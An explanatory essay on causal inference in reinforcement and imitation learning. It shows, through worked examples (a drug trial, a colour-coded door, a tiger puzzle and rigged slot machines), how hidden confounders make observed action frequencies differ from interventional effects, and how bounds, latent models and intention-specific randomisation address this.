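# Hidden confounders in learning from observed behaviour: when modelling interventions changes the chosen action

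## Why watching an action and taking it can teach different things

Learning from observed behaviour means working out what to do from records of what somebody else did. Hospitals keep files on which patients got which drug and who recovered, engineers film human drivers, and language models train on text that people wrote. The person or agent whose behaviour is recorded is called the demonstrator, or the expert when the learner's job is to copy that behaviour. Demonstrators act on goals, knowledge and inclinations (their intentions, for short) that are seldom recorded. An unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome is a confounder, and it can make a poor action look like the best one in the data.

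Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, point out that visits to the doctor are associated with illness, but staying away makes no patient healthier. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper first presented in 1994, uses the example of a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but not if somebody produced it by squeezing the instrument. Ordinary conditional probability has only one expression for both situations, and Pearl wanted a separate expression for each. Nobody is misled by examples this easy, but people are misled when the demonstrator knew something and the learner cannot tell what it was.

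Most of the terms here come from reinforcement learning, the study of learning to act for reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the chooser can see, and a reward is a number that scores the result. In a bandit, the simplest decision problem, the chooser picks one of several actions ("arms") and collects a reward, and each round starts afresh. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state that actions can change. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so a good policy has to account for future rewards. The behaviour policy is the rule the demonstrator follows, which may use information that the learner never gets.

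### Mechanisms, and what it means to intervene on one

A structural causal model describes precisely how a set of records came about. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a definition with four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable, which computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing the background variables at random and running the functions in order produces one record. Repeating this indefinitely gives the observational distribution, in which $P(y \mid x)$ is how often outcome $y$ follows action $x$. Unlike standard reinforcement learning models, a structural causal model includes a function for the demonstrator's choice, alongside those for the weather or the patient's body.

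An intervention replaces one function in the model with a constant and leaves everything else unchanged, including the background variables. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) defines a causal effect this way and traces the idea of wiping out equations to the economists Strotz and Wold in 1960. The intervention is written $do(x)$, and the interventional distribution $P(y \mid do(x))$ gives how often $y$ would follow if the learner itself set the action to $x$.

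*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95% have hypertension as a symptom, and none of the other patients do. Physicians give a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, all of the resistant patients survive and none of the others do. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

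In the resulting records, 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive. A naive learner, which takes these frequencies to be the effects of the actions, would give the drug to everybody, and 25% would survive. A causal learner, which chooses by the interventional distribution, would give it to nobody if it had to make the same choice for every patient, and 40% would survive.

### The same sum with different weights

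Let $u$ stand for the hidden variable. Three things happen in order: nature draws $u$, the demonstrator picks $x$ with a probability that may depend on $u$, and the outcome follows from both. The probability of a complete record is therefore

$$P(u, x, y) = P(u)\,P(x \mid u)\,P(y \mid x, u).$$

Setting the action by hand removes the demonstrator's factor, $P(x \mid u)$, and leaves the other two alone. Summing over $u$ gives the adjustment formula:

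$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_u P(u)\,P(y \mid x, u).$$

Somebody who merely watches keeps the demonstrator's factor and divides by $P(x)$, because only records with action $x$ count. By Bayes' rule $P(u)\,P(x \mid u)/P(x)$ is $P(u \mid x)$, so

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, u).$$

The two sums contain the same outcome probabilities and differ only in how they weight $u$. The sum for acting weights each value of $u$ by its overall frequency, $P(u)$. The sum for watching multiplies that weight by $P(x \mid u)/P(x)$, because it includes only cases where the demonstrator chose $x$. In the drug example, physicians treat 86% of resistant patients and 29% of patients overall, so the ratio is about three and the weight on resistance rises from 25% to 74%.

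| | Resistant, among those who got it | Survival if resistant | Survival if not | Survival in the records | Survival if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 74% | 100% | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| No drug | 5% | 70% | 30% | 32% | 40% |

Resistance is hard to measure, but the learner doesn't have to. Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for which recorded variables can be used instead. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, a set of variables passes if the action affects none of them and together they block every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow *into* the action. (Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already blocked there, and adjusting for the variable, or for something it affects, removes the block.) In the drug example, the only back-door path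 runs from the drug back to hypertension, then back to resistance, and on to survival. Adjusting for hypertension blocks this path, so the adjustment formula works with hypertension in place of $u$. Treated people survive in 100% of cases with hypertension and 1.6% of cases without it. Weighting these rates by the shares of people with and without hypertension, 23.75% and 76.25%, gives 25%, the right answer. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls any variables for which the formula holds "admissible", and the direct causes of the action always qualify if the records contain them.

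A learner that can see hypertension can raise survival to 47% by treating exactly the patients who have it. The physicians achieved 44%, which is better than treating everyone or treating no one, because they gave the drug mostly to people it helped. The 25% is therefore not a measure of how well they chose treatments.

The formula also needs $P(y \mid x, u)$ for every combination of $x$ and $u$, and sometimes the demonstrator never tried one. In a clinic that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe, physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. On an age scale from 0 to 1, treatment 0 cures everybody younger than 0.4, and treatment 1 cures everybody younger than a slightly lower limit, say 0.3. In the records, treatment 0 cures nobody, since all its patients are past 0.8, and treatment 1 cures 37.5%. If every patient received the same treatment,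 treatment 0 would cure 40% and treatment 1 would cure 30%. Recording the patients' ages would not solve the problem, because no young patient ever got treatment 0 and so the records don't show how one would have fared. The clinic violates a condition statisticians call positivity, which requires every action to have some chance of occurring in every kind of case.

When decisions are made in sequence, the same problem arises at every step. In a confounded MDP, a hidden variable affects the demonstrator's action, the reward and the next state. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee give the example of a shop whose manager decides each day whether to restock, while an unrecorded operating error affects the decision, the day's profit and the next day's stock. In the records, the expected profit is 0.1 a day whether or not the manager orders, and whether the shelves are full or empty. If the error does not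 affect the choice, one option in each state earns 0.82 and the other 0.18. The better rule, oddly for a shop, orders when the shelves are full. With future profits discounted by a tenth per day, that rule is worth 8.2 and the manager's policy is worth 1.

### Two worlds with identical records

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives a short proof that no learner, however clever, could find the right weights from the records alone. Let $Z$ be a fair coin, landing 0 or 1, which the demonstrator sees but the records omit. The demonstrator always chooses the action that matches the coin, so $A = Z$. The proof uses two possible worlds: a lever world, where the outcome equals the action ($Y = A$), and a coin world, where the outcome equals the coin ($Y = Z$) and the action has no effect.

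Because the action and the coin always agree, half the records in either world show action 0 with outcome 0, and the other half show action 1 with outcome 1. If the learner sets $A = 1$ without looking at the coin, it always succeeds in the lever world, but in the coin world it succeeds only when the coin happens to land on 1, which is half the time. Any procedure that estimates this success rate from the records must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them, even with more records or a bigger network.

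As it stands, the example is fairly harmless, because playing 1 is best in the lever world and no worse than playing 0 in the coin world. A small fee for playing 1, equal to a tenth of the value of a success, changes that. Playing 1 now nets 0.9 on average in the lever world, against 0 for playing 0, and 0.4 in the coin world, against 0.5. The files from the two worlds still match line for line, fees included, but the best action is now 1 in the lever world and 0 in the coin world.

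The causal effect here is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would not determine it uniquely. Pearl notes that two models with the same observed distribution but different effects are enough to prove that an effect is not identifiable. However, his definition considers only distributions in which every combination of values has a nonzero probability, and half the combinations never occur in the coin-and-lever file. Those missing combinations might be the only reason the effect cannot be identified.

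A hidden confounder can hide a real effect as well as create the appearance of a false one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues describe two worlds in which all four combinations of drug and recovery are equally common, so the records show no connection between them. In one world, the drug does nothing. In the other, the outcomes depend on two hidden coin flips. The demonstrator gives a patient the drug only when the coins match, and the patient recovers if the first coin lands heads. The drug would also cure patients whose first coin landed tails and second heads, but they never receive it because their coins don't match. Giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

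Nor are these freak cases. The same authors prove that every structural causal model has a twin with the same observational distribution and different effects of interventions. It is one half of a theorem about what Pearl calls the causal hierarchy, which sorts questions into three levels:

- Association, or seeing: how likely is survival, given that a patient took the drug?
- Intervention, or doing: how likely is survival if the learner gives the drug?
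- Counterfactuals, or imagining: would this patient, who went without the drug and lived, have lived with it?

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. This applies to the step from doing to imagining as well as the step from seeing to doing. In the drug example, about 89% of the untreated survivors would have died on the drug. That figure follows from the full model, but no trial could measure it directly because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. The other half of the theorem is that even complete knowledge of interventions almost never determines all counterfactuals.

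All this applies to data alone. Adjusting for hypertension let us infer the effect of an action from observations because we also had a diagram, which included the assumption that physicians had no other clue to resistance. That assumption rules out the twin. If it is false, the 25% is unjustified, and the records may not reveal the problem.

### When watching is good enough

The two distributions often agree. Yu lists three conditions that together guarantee this: the recorded outcome of an action is the one that setting the action would have produced; among cases with the same recorded history, the demonstrator's choice is unrelated to how each action would have turned out; and every action has some chance of being taken. Confounders can violate the second condition, but it can be satisfied in a few ordinary ways.

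A learner that gathers its own data cannot react to a light it does not see, so its choices are connected to the hidden variable only through its own history, and the ratio $P(x \mid u)/P(x)$ is 1. Schulte and Poupart therefore argue that learning by direct interaction is already causal and needs no special machinery. Their premise is that an agent is aware of the causes of its own actions. That seems right for a program whose inputs are all recorded, but it is more doubtful for people. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee cite neuroscience research suggesting that unconscious processes shape a choice before the person is aware of making it. Using a random number to pick the action is more reliable because it does not require self-knowledge.

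Sometimes a learner can see everything the demonstrator used to choose an action. Once those direct causes are known, the expected outcome is the same whether somebody set the action or it came about in the usual way. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a hockey player who shoots only when fit and close to the goal, and who then scores if the goalkeeper is unfit. Player and goalkeeper are each fit half the time. A coach who cannot tell whether the player is fit sees half of the close-range shots go in. If the coach orders a shot from there, it goes in only a quarter of the time, because the player may be unfit and an unfit player doesn't score. For a player who knows they are fit, the chance is one half in both cases. The problem doesn't arise in the board game Go either, because everything that matters is on the board, so a program can safely learn from the games of masters.

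A variable hidden from the learner does not cause confounding if it did not influence the demonstrator's choice. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studies robot arms that push objects of unknown mass and friction, both of which strongly affect where an object ends up. If the behaviour policy chose each push from the recorded history alone, heavy and light objects with the same history got the same distribution of pushes. Then $P(u \mid h, a) = P(u \mid h)$, where $h$ is the history and $a$ the push, so the two sums have equal weights. The learner's uncertainty about the mass makes its predictions less precise but does not bias them. The predictions would be biased if an operator had felt the weight of each object and adjusted the push to suit, without recording the weight in the log.

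### Misjudged effects and misread actions

So far, the learner has studied someone else's actions and misjudged their effects by using $P(u \mid x)$ where it should use $P(u)$. For example, suppose a learner watches people open a door by pressing one of two buttons. It makes this mistake if those people could see a coloured light that showed which button to press and the learner could not.

An imitator can also go wrong without estimating the effects of actions at all. It learns to predict the expert's next action from the history so far. During training, the actions in that history are the expert's, so they are good evidence about what the expert knew. Once the imitator runs by itself, the actions are its own. If it still reads them as the expert's, it mistakes its own guesses for evidence. For example, an imitator facing five slot machines might pull one at random and conclude from the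 pull that this machine must be the good one. An imitating policy that treats its own past actions as evidence in this way is a conditional policy, while an interventional policy learns only from what followed those actions.

An imitator can also do worse than the demonstrator simply because it has less information. Yu observes that an imitator which copies the coin-watching demonstrator's frequencies, half zeros and half ones, loses the link between action and coin. If success depends on matching the coin, the demonstrator always wins and the imitator wins half the time. This can happen even if the imitator has not misjudged any effect or misread any of its own actions. It cannot see the coin, so it can do no better until something else reveals how the coin fell.

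## A door, a coloured light and a learner who cannot see the colour

A naive learner and a causal learner can count the same records correctly and still choose different actions. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A door has two buttons, A and B, and a light that is red 60% of the time and green the rest. Only button A opens the door when the light is red, and only B opens it when the light is green. The learner is colour-blind. It knows that the light matters as well as the button, but not which button goes with which colour.

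The learner can't see the colour, so it must choose a button without using it. Button A opens the door whenever the light is red, so $P(\text{open} \mid do(A)) = 0.6$, and by the same reasoning $P(\text{open} \mid do(B)) = 0.4$. The learner should therefore press A, provided it can find out that A is more likely to open the door.

### Why the worse button looks better

Suppose the learner watches somebody who sees the colour, and who presses A 95% of the time on red and 50% of the time on green. (These two percentages are an invented illustration. Gasse and colleagues use a different demonstrator, who appears below.) There are four kinds of event:

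| Light (not in the records) | Button | Door | Share of all presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | opens | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Red | B | stays shut | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Green | A | stays shut | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Green | B | opens | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 |

Without the first column, the learner can still work out how often each button opened the door:

$$P(\text{open} \mid A) = \frac{0.57}{0.57 + 0.20} = \frac{0.57}{0.77} \approx 0.74, \qquad P(\text{open} \mid B) = \frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.03} = \frac{0.20}{0.23} \approx 0.87.$$

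The naive learner presses B, expecting the door to open 87% of the time, but it opens only 40% of the time. The causal learner presses A and opens the door 60% of the time. The demonstrator succeeds 77% of the time, which neither learner can match without seeing the light.

B has a high success rate in the records because the demonstrator almost never presses it when the light is red, which is when B fails. The light is green in 87% of the demonstrator's presses of B but in only 40% of all cases. The learner can't see the colour, so about 40% of its presses of B would be on green. A looks worse than B because the demonstrator presses A on half of the green lights, when A can't work.

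It is possible to say exactly which demonstrators mislead the naive learner. Let $r$ be the probability that the demonstrator presses A on red, and $g$ the probability of pressing A on green. Comparing the odds of success after each button shows that B looks better whenever

$$0.36\,r(1-r) < 0.16\,g(1-g).$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. So the naive learner goes wrong when the demonstrator is much more consistent on red than on green.

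Better demonstrations can give worse estimates of what the buttons do. If the demonstrator always presses the right button, the door opens after every press of A and every press of B, so both buttons look certain to work and the naive learner has no reason to prefer either. The records would be the same if the door opened whichever button anyone pressed, which is the two-world problem from the previous section.

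### What the records establish anyway

The records do rule some values out. To find the success rate of $do(A)$, split the cases by what the demonstrator did. In 77% of cases the demonstrator pressed A, and forcing A would have changed nothing, so those cases contribute the 0.57 in which the door opened. In the other 23% the demonstrator pressed B, and the records don't show what A would have done. It might have failed every time or worked every time. So the true rate lies between 0.57 and 0.57 + 0.23 = 0.80. In general,

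$$P(a, \text{open}) \;\le\; P(\text{open} \mid do(a)) \;\le\; P(a, \text{open}) + 1 - P(a).$$

For B, the range is from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.77 = 0.97. Economists call these worst-case limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They are the simplest form of partial identification, which means deriving the range of values compatible with the data when the data don't determine a single value. The bounds require no assumption about what the demonstrator saw.

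The two ranges overlap, so the learner can't tell from the data which button is better. Data from any other single demonstrator wouldn't have been enough either. The lower limit for A can't exceed the share of cases in which the demonstrator pressed A, and the upper limit for B can't fall below the share in which the demonstrator did not press B. With two buttons these shares are equal, so the ranges can at best touch.

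A cautious learner compares the lower limits and still has a reason to press A, since 0.57 is higher than 0.20. Pressing A also limits the possible regret, because A could be at most 0.40 worse than B, while B could be as much as 0.60 worse than A. An optimistic learner would compare the upper limits and press B.

The cautious learner doesn't always choose the better button, though. The lower limit counts the demonstrator's successes, so it depends on how often the demonstrator used a button as well as how well the button worked. Suppose the demonstrator presses B on every green light, but A on only half the red ones and B on the rest. The lower limits are then 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so the cautious learner presses B. The naive learner sees that A opened the door every time and B only 57% of the time, so it presses A. Here the naive learner is right, by luck. The cautious learner's guarantee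 that B will work at least 40% of the time still holds.

Gasse and colleagues tested six demonstrators, and the code for *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* gives their exact probabilities. The frequencies and ranges below follow from those probabilities.

| Presses A on red / on green | Opened after A | Opened after B | Naive learner presses | Range for $do(A)$ | Range for $do(B)$ |
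|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 40% (good but noisy) | 77% | 80% | B | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| 100% / 0% (perfect) | 100% | 100% | either | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| 0% / 100% (always wrong) | 0% | 0% | either | 0.00 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| 50% / 50% (random) | 60% | 40% | A | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 100% / 80% (biased, makes B look good) | 65% | 100% | B | 0.60 to 0.68 | 0.08 to 1.00 |
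| 80% / 100% (biased, makes A look good) | 55% | 0% | A | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.88 |

Every range contains the true value, 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, but the frequencies are right only for the random demonstrator. For the last demonstrator, the naive learner presses the correct button because it wrongly believes that B never works.

### Facts that would settle the question

If the demonstrator calls out the colour before each press, the learner can use the adjustment formula with colour as the recorded variable. For A, this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. The formula also requires positivity, which a perfect demonstrator violates by never pressing A on green.

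A fact about the door can also give the learner each button's success rate. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of the two buttons works on every occasion. Then whenever the demonstrator pressed B and the door stayed shut, A would have opened it, and vice versa. The success rate is therefore exactly 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.60 for A and 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 for B. The learner doesn't need to see the colours or press any buttons itself, and the method works even with a perfect demonstrator. Gasse and colleagues don't give the learner this fact, which is why their problem is hard.

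A second demonstrator can also help, as long as both face the same mix of lights. Gasse and colleagues suggest watching several people as an extension of their method. In the table, the perfect demonstrator's records put A at 0.60 or more and B at 0.40 or more, while the records of the one who is always wrong put A at 0.60 or less and B at 0.40 or less. Together they fix A at 0.60 and B at 0.40, though neither set of records would be enough alone.

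A learner can also use proxies, recorded variables that carry some information about the hidden one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) does this for sequential problems with a hidden context. It shows that ordinary model learning is inconsistent on such data, meaning that more records do not bring it to the right answer. If the proxies are informative enough, the paper's method recovers the expected reward from recorded states, actions and rewards.

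### Adding the learner's own presses

The learner can avoid the confounding most directly by pressing the buttons itself. But trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous, and Gasse and colleagues wanted to know whether a large record of observed behaviour could reduce the number needed without misleading the learner. Their method has three steps.

1. Label each record with who acted: $i = 0$ for the demonstrator and $i = 1$ for the learner.
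2. Fit one model to both sets of records, with a hidden (latent) variable $z$ standing in for whatever the demonstrator may have seen. The model contains the frequency of each hidden value, $q(z)$, and the door's response, $q(y \mid z, x)$, where $x$ is the button and $y$ is what the door does. Both sets of records share these two parts. Only the rule for choosing buttons differs: the demonstrator's may depend on $z$ and the learner's may not.
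3. Throw away the demonstrator's rule and average the door's response over the hidden values.

For the door, the model assigns the following probabilities to a watched record and to one of the learner's own:

$$q(x, y \mid i{=}0) = \sum_z q(z)\, q(x \mid z, i{=}0)\, q(y \mid z, x),$$

$$q(x, y \mid i{=}1) = q(x \mid i{=}1) \sum_z q(z)\, q(y \mid z, x).$$

Training chooses the parts that make all the records jointly most probable. Step 3 then computes $\sum_z q(z)\,q(y \mid z, x)$, which is the adjustment formula with the invented variable $z$ in place of a recorded one. The variable $z$ needn't correspond to colour, as long as the model reproduces both sets of frequencies.

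Suppose button B opened the door 80% of the time for the demonstrator and 40% of the time for the learner. If a naive learner ignores the label and pools hundreds of watched records with a dozen of its own, its average will be close to 80%. A model that uses the label can explain the gap by assuming that the demonstrator chose B on favourable occasions.

In problems with many steps, the hidden variable can change over time, and the learner keeps a running estimate of it from the history. When the learner is acting, it updates this estimate from the results of its actions, not from its choice of them, so the method also avoids the imitator's mistake of treating its own actions as evidence about the hidden variable.

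### What the method guarantees

Gasse and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct if $z$ has at least as many possible values as the real hidden state. They also prove that if a learner has unlimited watched records, its estimates stay inside the worst-case ranges, however few presses it has made and however they turned out. This second result also covers sequences of actions, with limits that loosen as the sequence gets longer. The watched records exclude some models that would otherwise have been possible, so they always give a stronger guarantee than having no records.

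In the worked example, the demonstrator presses A on 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones. The learner then presses each button ten times and, by bad luck, each opens the door five times. From these trials alone, the learner would estimate a 0.5 probability of opening the door with either button. But the records of the demonstrator imply that the probability for A is at least 0.54, so the learner raises its estimate for A to 0.54, leaves B at 0.5, and presses A.

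After ten presses of each button and with no watched records, a learner that chooses whichever button did better, tossing a coin if they tie, chooses A about 81% of the time. If it first moves each estimate into its range, it chooses A about 90% of the time, which roughly halves its errors. It can still choose wrongly. If A had worked four times in ten and B six, the learner would have raised its estimate for A to 0.54 and still pressed B.

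The same example shows that the estimate in the first result can be wrong on average, although Gasse and colleagues call it unbiased. With ten presses, the learner's average estimate of A comes out above the true 0.60, because it raises low estimates to 0.54 and leaves most high ones unchanged. The error does disappear as the learner's own presses accumulate. If the learner never presses anything, the model can settle anywhere in the range.

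Zhang and Bareinboim had earlier computed the ranges first, then had a learner explore within them. Gasse and colleagues object that this treats the limits as exact, when they are only estimated from finite data. In their own method, the weight given to each kind of record depends on how many records of that kind there are.

### Trials on the door and on a tiger

Gasse and colleagues ran the door problem with up to 512 watched presses and between 1 and 512 of the learner's own. They trained the same model on the learner's presses alone, on all the presses pooled without labels, and on all the presses with labels. They scored each version by its distance from the true probabilities and by how often the button it selected opened the door. With the good but noisy demonstrator, the labelled model came close to the true probabilities with fewer presses than the other two. Pooling without labels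 did well at first, but it took many of the learner's own presses to correct its bias.

The second problem is a standard puzzle in which the learner faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other earns 10. The learner can give up one point to listen for a roar, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After each opening, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. An episode lasts 50 steps. The demonstrator knows where the tiger is.

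A very good demonstrator never opens the wrong door, so every recorded opening earns 10 points. Someone who doesn't know where the tiger is loses 45 points on average by opening a door at random. The naive learner overrated opening doors and scored badly. The labelled model made the same mistake when it had only one, two or four episodes of its own, but it recovered quickly and reached the best policy sooner than a learner without the demonstrator's records.

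When the demonstrator was very bad, no recorded opening ever earned anything, so the naive learner preferred just to listen and scored about −51 points per episode, a poor but safe result. The labelled model at first earned less, even though it was closer to the truth, because both models were still rough and it began opening doors before it knew enough to choose between them.

*Using Confounded Data in Offline RL* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2022), a later workshop talk, presents the tiger problem alongside a grid world, in which the learner moves around a board of squares. The code runs the same three kinds of training on the grid world. The journal version, *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023), reaches the same conclusion as the first paper, that a learner needs more trials of its own if it uses confounded records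 naively and fewer if it uses them correctly. The door and tiger problems are both small enough to write out as tables of probabilities, and in both the model had 32 hidden values to work with, far more than the problem needed. Fitting a hidden variable to camera images or patient histories is much harder, which Gasse and colleagues name as a limitation.

### When only the records omit the colour

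*Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees every relevant feature of a case when it acts, but has old records that contain only some of those features. For example, a hospital might have removed patients' income and social background from its records for privacy, although doctors took them into account.

They assume that the expected reward of each action is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. In the door problem, let the features be a constant 1, which the file contains, and a number that is 1 on red and 0 on green, which it omits. The success rate of A is then $w_0 + w_1$ on red and $w_0$ on green. Averaging over the demonstrator's presses of A in the invented example, 74% of which fell on red lights, gives

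$$w_0 + 0.74\,w_1 = 0.74.$$

So the file gives an equation relating the two weights, though not the value of either, and the learner has one unknown to find instead of two. A single press of A on a green light leaves the door shut, which shows that $w_0 = 0$, and the equation then gives $w_1 = 1$. In general, if there are $d$ features and the file contains $L$ of them, ordinary regression on the recorded features yields $L$ such equations for each action, so the learner only has to explore in the remaining $d - L$ directions. If the equations are known exactly, the guaranteed limit on its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) is proportional to $d - L$ instead of $d$.

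The 0.74 on the left is hard to get because it is the share of A presses made when the light was red, and the file doesn't record colours. Tennenholtz and colleagues get it by asking the demonstrator. Whenever a new case arrives, the learner describes it in full and asks what the demonstrator would have done, and nobody has to act on the answer. This is easy if the demonstrator was an old traffic-light program, but if the records come from a clinic, it requires a doctor willing to answer.

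Estimating the equations this way adds a penalty to the guarantee, and in the worst case the penalty grows with the number of actions. The theory therefore guarantees a clear gain only when the features greatly outnumber the actions. But in simulations with 30 features, 30 actions and a million old records, regret fell substantially as the file included more of the features, even when the learner had to estimate the equations.

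This method and the latent model suit different situations. Gasse and colleagues' learner never sees the light's colour, never consults the demonstrator, and can succeed at most 60% of the time. The learner in Tennenholtz and colleagues' setting can eventually open the door every time, because it sees the light and only has to learn what the colours mean.

### When watching adds little

A learner that has made hundreds of presses gains almost nothing from the ranges, because its own estimates will fall inside them anyway. The records also provide little information about an action the demonstrator rarely took. The width of the range is $1 - P(a)$, so a button pressed 8% of the time has a range 0.92 wide, and a button never pressed has a range from 0 to 1.

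In the door trials, the labelled model learned faster than a learner using only its own presses when the demonstrator was perfect, but not clearly faster when the demonstrator was always wrong. The two demonstrators' records are equally informative, because swapping the names of the buttons, and swapping "open" with "shut", turns one set into the other. The fitting procedure or chance probably explains the difference, since Gasse and colleagues averaged over only ten runs.

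Labelling can waste information when the demonstrator presses at random or is also colour-blind. That demonstrator's records are as good as the learner's own, and pooling them gives 0.60 and 0.40 directly. The worst-case ranges for the random demonstrator, 0.30 to 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.70, are much less useful. With a random demonstrator on the tiger problem, the pooled model learned fastest, and Gasse and colleagues suspect that the labelled model spent time searching for a confounder that wasn't there. They give Atari video games as a case where pooling is reasonable, because a human player sees and hears the same game as the program. The label is unnecessary if the demonstrator is known to act at random or to have only the information the learner has.

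## Slot machines that respond to what the gambler intended to play

The colour-blind learner at the door could not do better than 60%, because nothing it could observe varied with the colour of the light. People often have an inclination that varies with the hidden variable, and they can notice it without knowing where it comes from. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino where a player who knows the exact effect of every action still wins less often than one who also notices which action they were about to take.

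The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Its managers have discovered that which machine a gambler goes for depends only on whether the gambler is drunk ($D = 1$) and whether the machines' lights are blinking ($B = 1$). The rule is $X = D \oplus B$, where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so gamblers go for M1 if $D$ and $B$ are equal and M2 if they differ. Half the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and the two are independent, so each row of the table below covers a quarter of all visits. The machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk, and the managers have set the payouts to exploit the rule. The gamblers don't know that drink and lights affect their choice.

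| Gambler | Lights | Goes for | M1 pays out | M2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination play M1 in the first and last rows, where it pays out 10% and 20% of the time, and M2 in the middle rows, where it pays out at the same rates. They win 15% of the time on either machine.

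The law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and pay them to play a machine picked at random. M1 then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, and so does M2. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

A player who notices which machine they were about to play, and then switches to the other, plays M2 in the first and last rows and M1 in the middle ones. The average is (50 + 40)/2 = 45% in both cases. A player who could see $D$ and $B$ would do no better, because the machine a gambler is *not* drawn to is the better one in every row.

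A naive learner compares 15% with 15% and a causal learner compares 30% with 30%, so neither has a reason to prefer one machine, and both win 30% of the time whichever they pick. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran several standard bandit algorithms on the casino, and none did better than choosing at random. The algorithms had judged the machines correctly, since each machine does pay out 30% of the time to people sent there regardless of inclination, but that figure averages over two groups of people who should play different machines.

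### Choosing by the intended machine

Instead of asking which machine pays best overall, the player can ask which pays best for people who are about to make the choice the player is about to make. If $x$ is the intended machine and $Y_a$ is the payout the player would get from machine $a$, the rule is to play

$$\arg\max_a \; E[\,Y_a \mid \text{intended } x\,].$$

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call this the regret decision criterion, because it asks in advance whether the player would regret following their inclination.

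When $a$ is the intended machine, the quantity is the success rate of people left to themselves, 15%. When $a$ is the other machine, it is a counterfactual, which belongs to the third of Pearl's levels. People drawn to M1 play M1 if nobody interferes, so how they would have done on M2 combines the choice they make when undisturbed with the outcome they would get if somebody redirected them. Statisticians call this kind of quantity the effect of treatment on the treated.

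No trial could measure the counterfactual about untreated survivors in the drug example, because it concerns people selected by their outcome. A gambler's intention comes before the outcome, so an experimenter can stop a gambler whose hand is on the lever, write down the intended machine, toss a coin to decide which machine the gambler plays, and record the result. Among gamblers who intended to play M1, the coin toss is unrelated to drink or lights, so comparing the two machines within that group is a fair experiment. For both machines, the results average 15% among gamblers who intended to play that machine and 45% among those who intended to play the other.

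This is intention-specific randomisation, which the inspectors could have done by asking each recruit one extra question. In *Counterfactual Randomization*, Forney and Bareinboim (2019) propose adding the same step to clinical trials to expose hidden confounders and reveal effects specific to particular patients and practitioners. An ordinary randomised trial removes the confounders' influence on treatment, but it also loses the information about the confounders that the doctor's or patient's own choice would have provided.

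With only two actions, simple algebra gives the same answer. Half the inspectors' recruits had been heading for M1 anyway, and the other half for M2. So the 30% that M1 paid in the inspection is an average over the two halves:

$$0.30 = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times E[\,Y_{M1} \mid \text{intended } M2\,].$$

The unknown term is therefore 0.45. A player who had watched the casino floor and read the inspectors' report could have worked out the winning strategy without playing.

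The criterion sometimes recommends following one's inclination. In the first worked example at the door, whichever button the demonstrator chose was usually the right one. A colour-blind learner who could ask the demonstrator "which were you going to press?" should therefore follow the answer, and would open the door 77% of the time instead of 60%.

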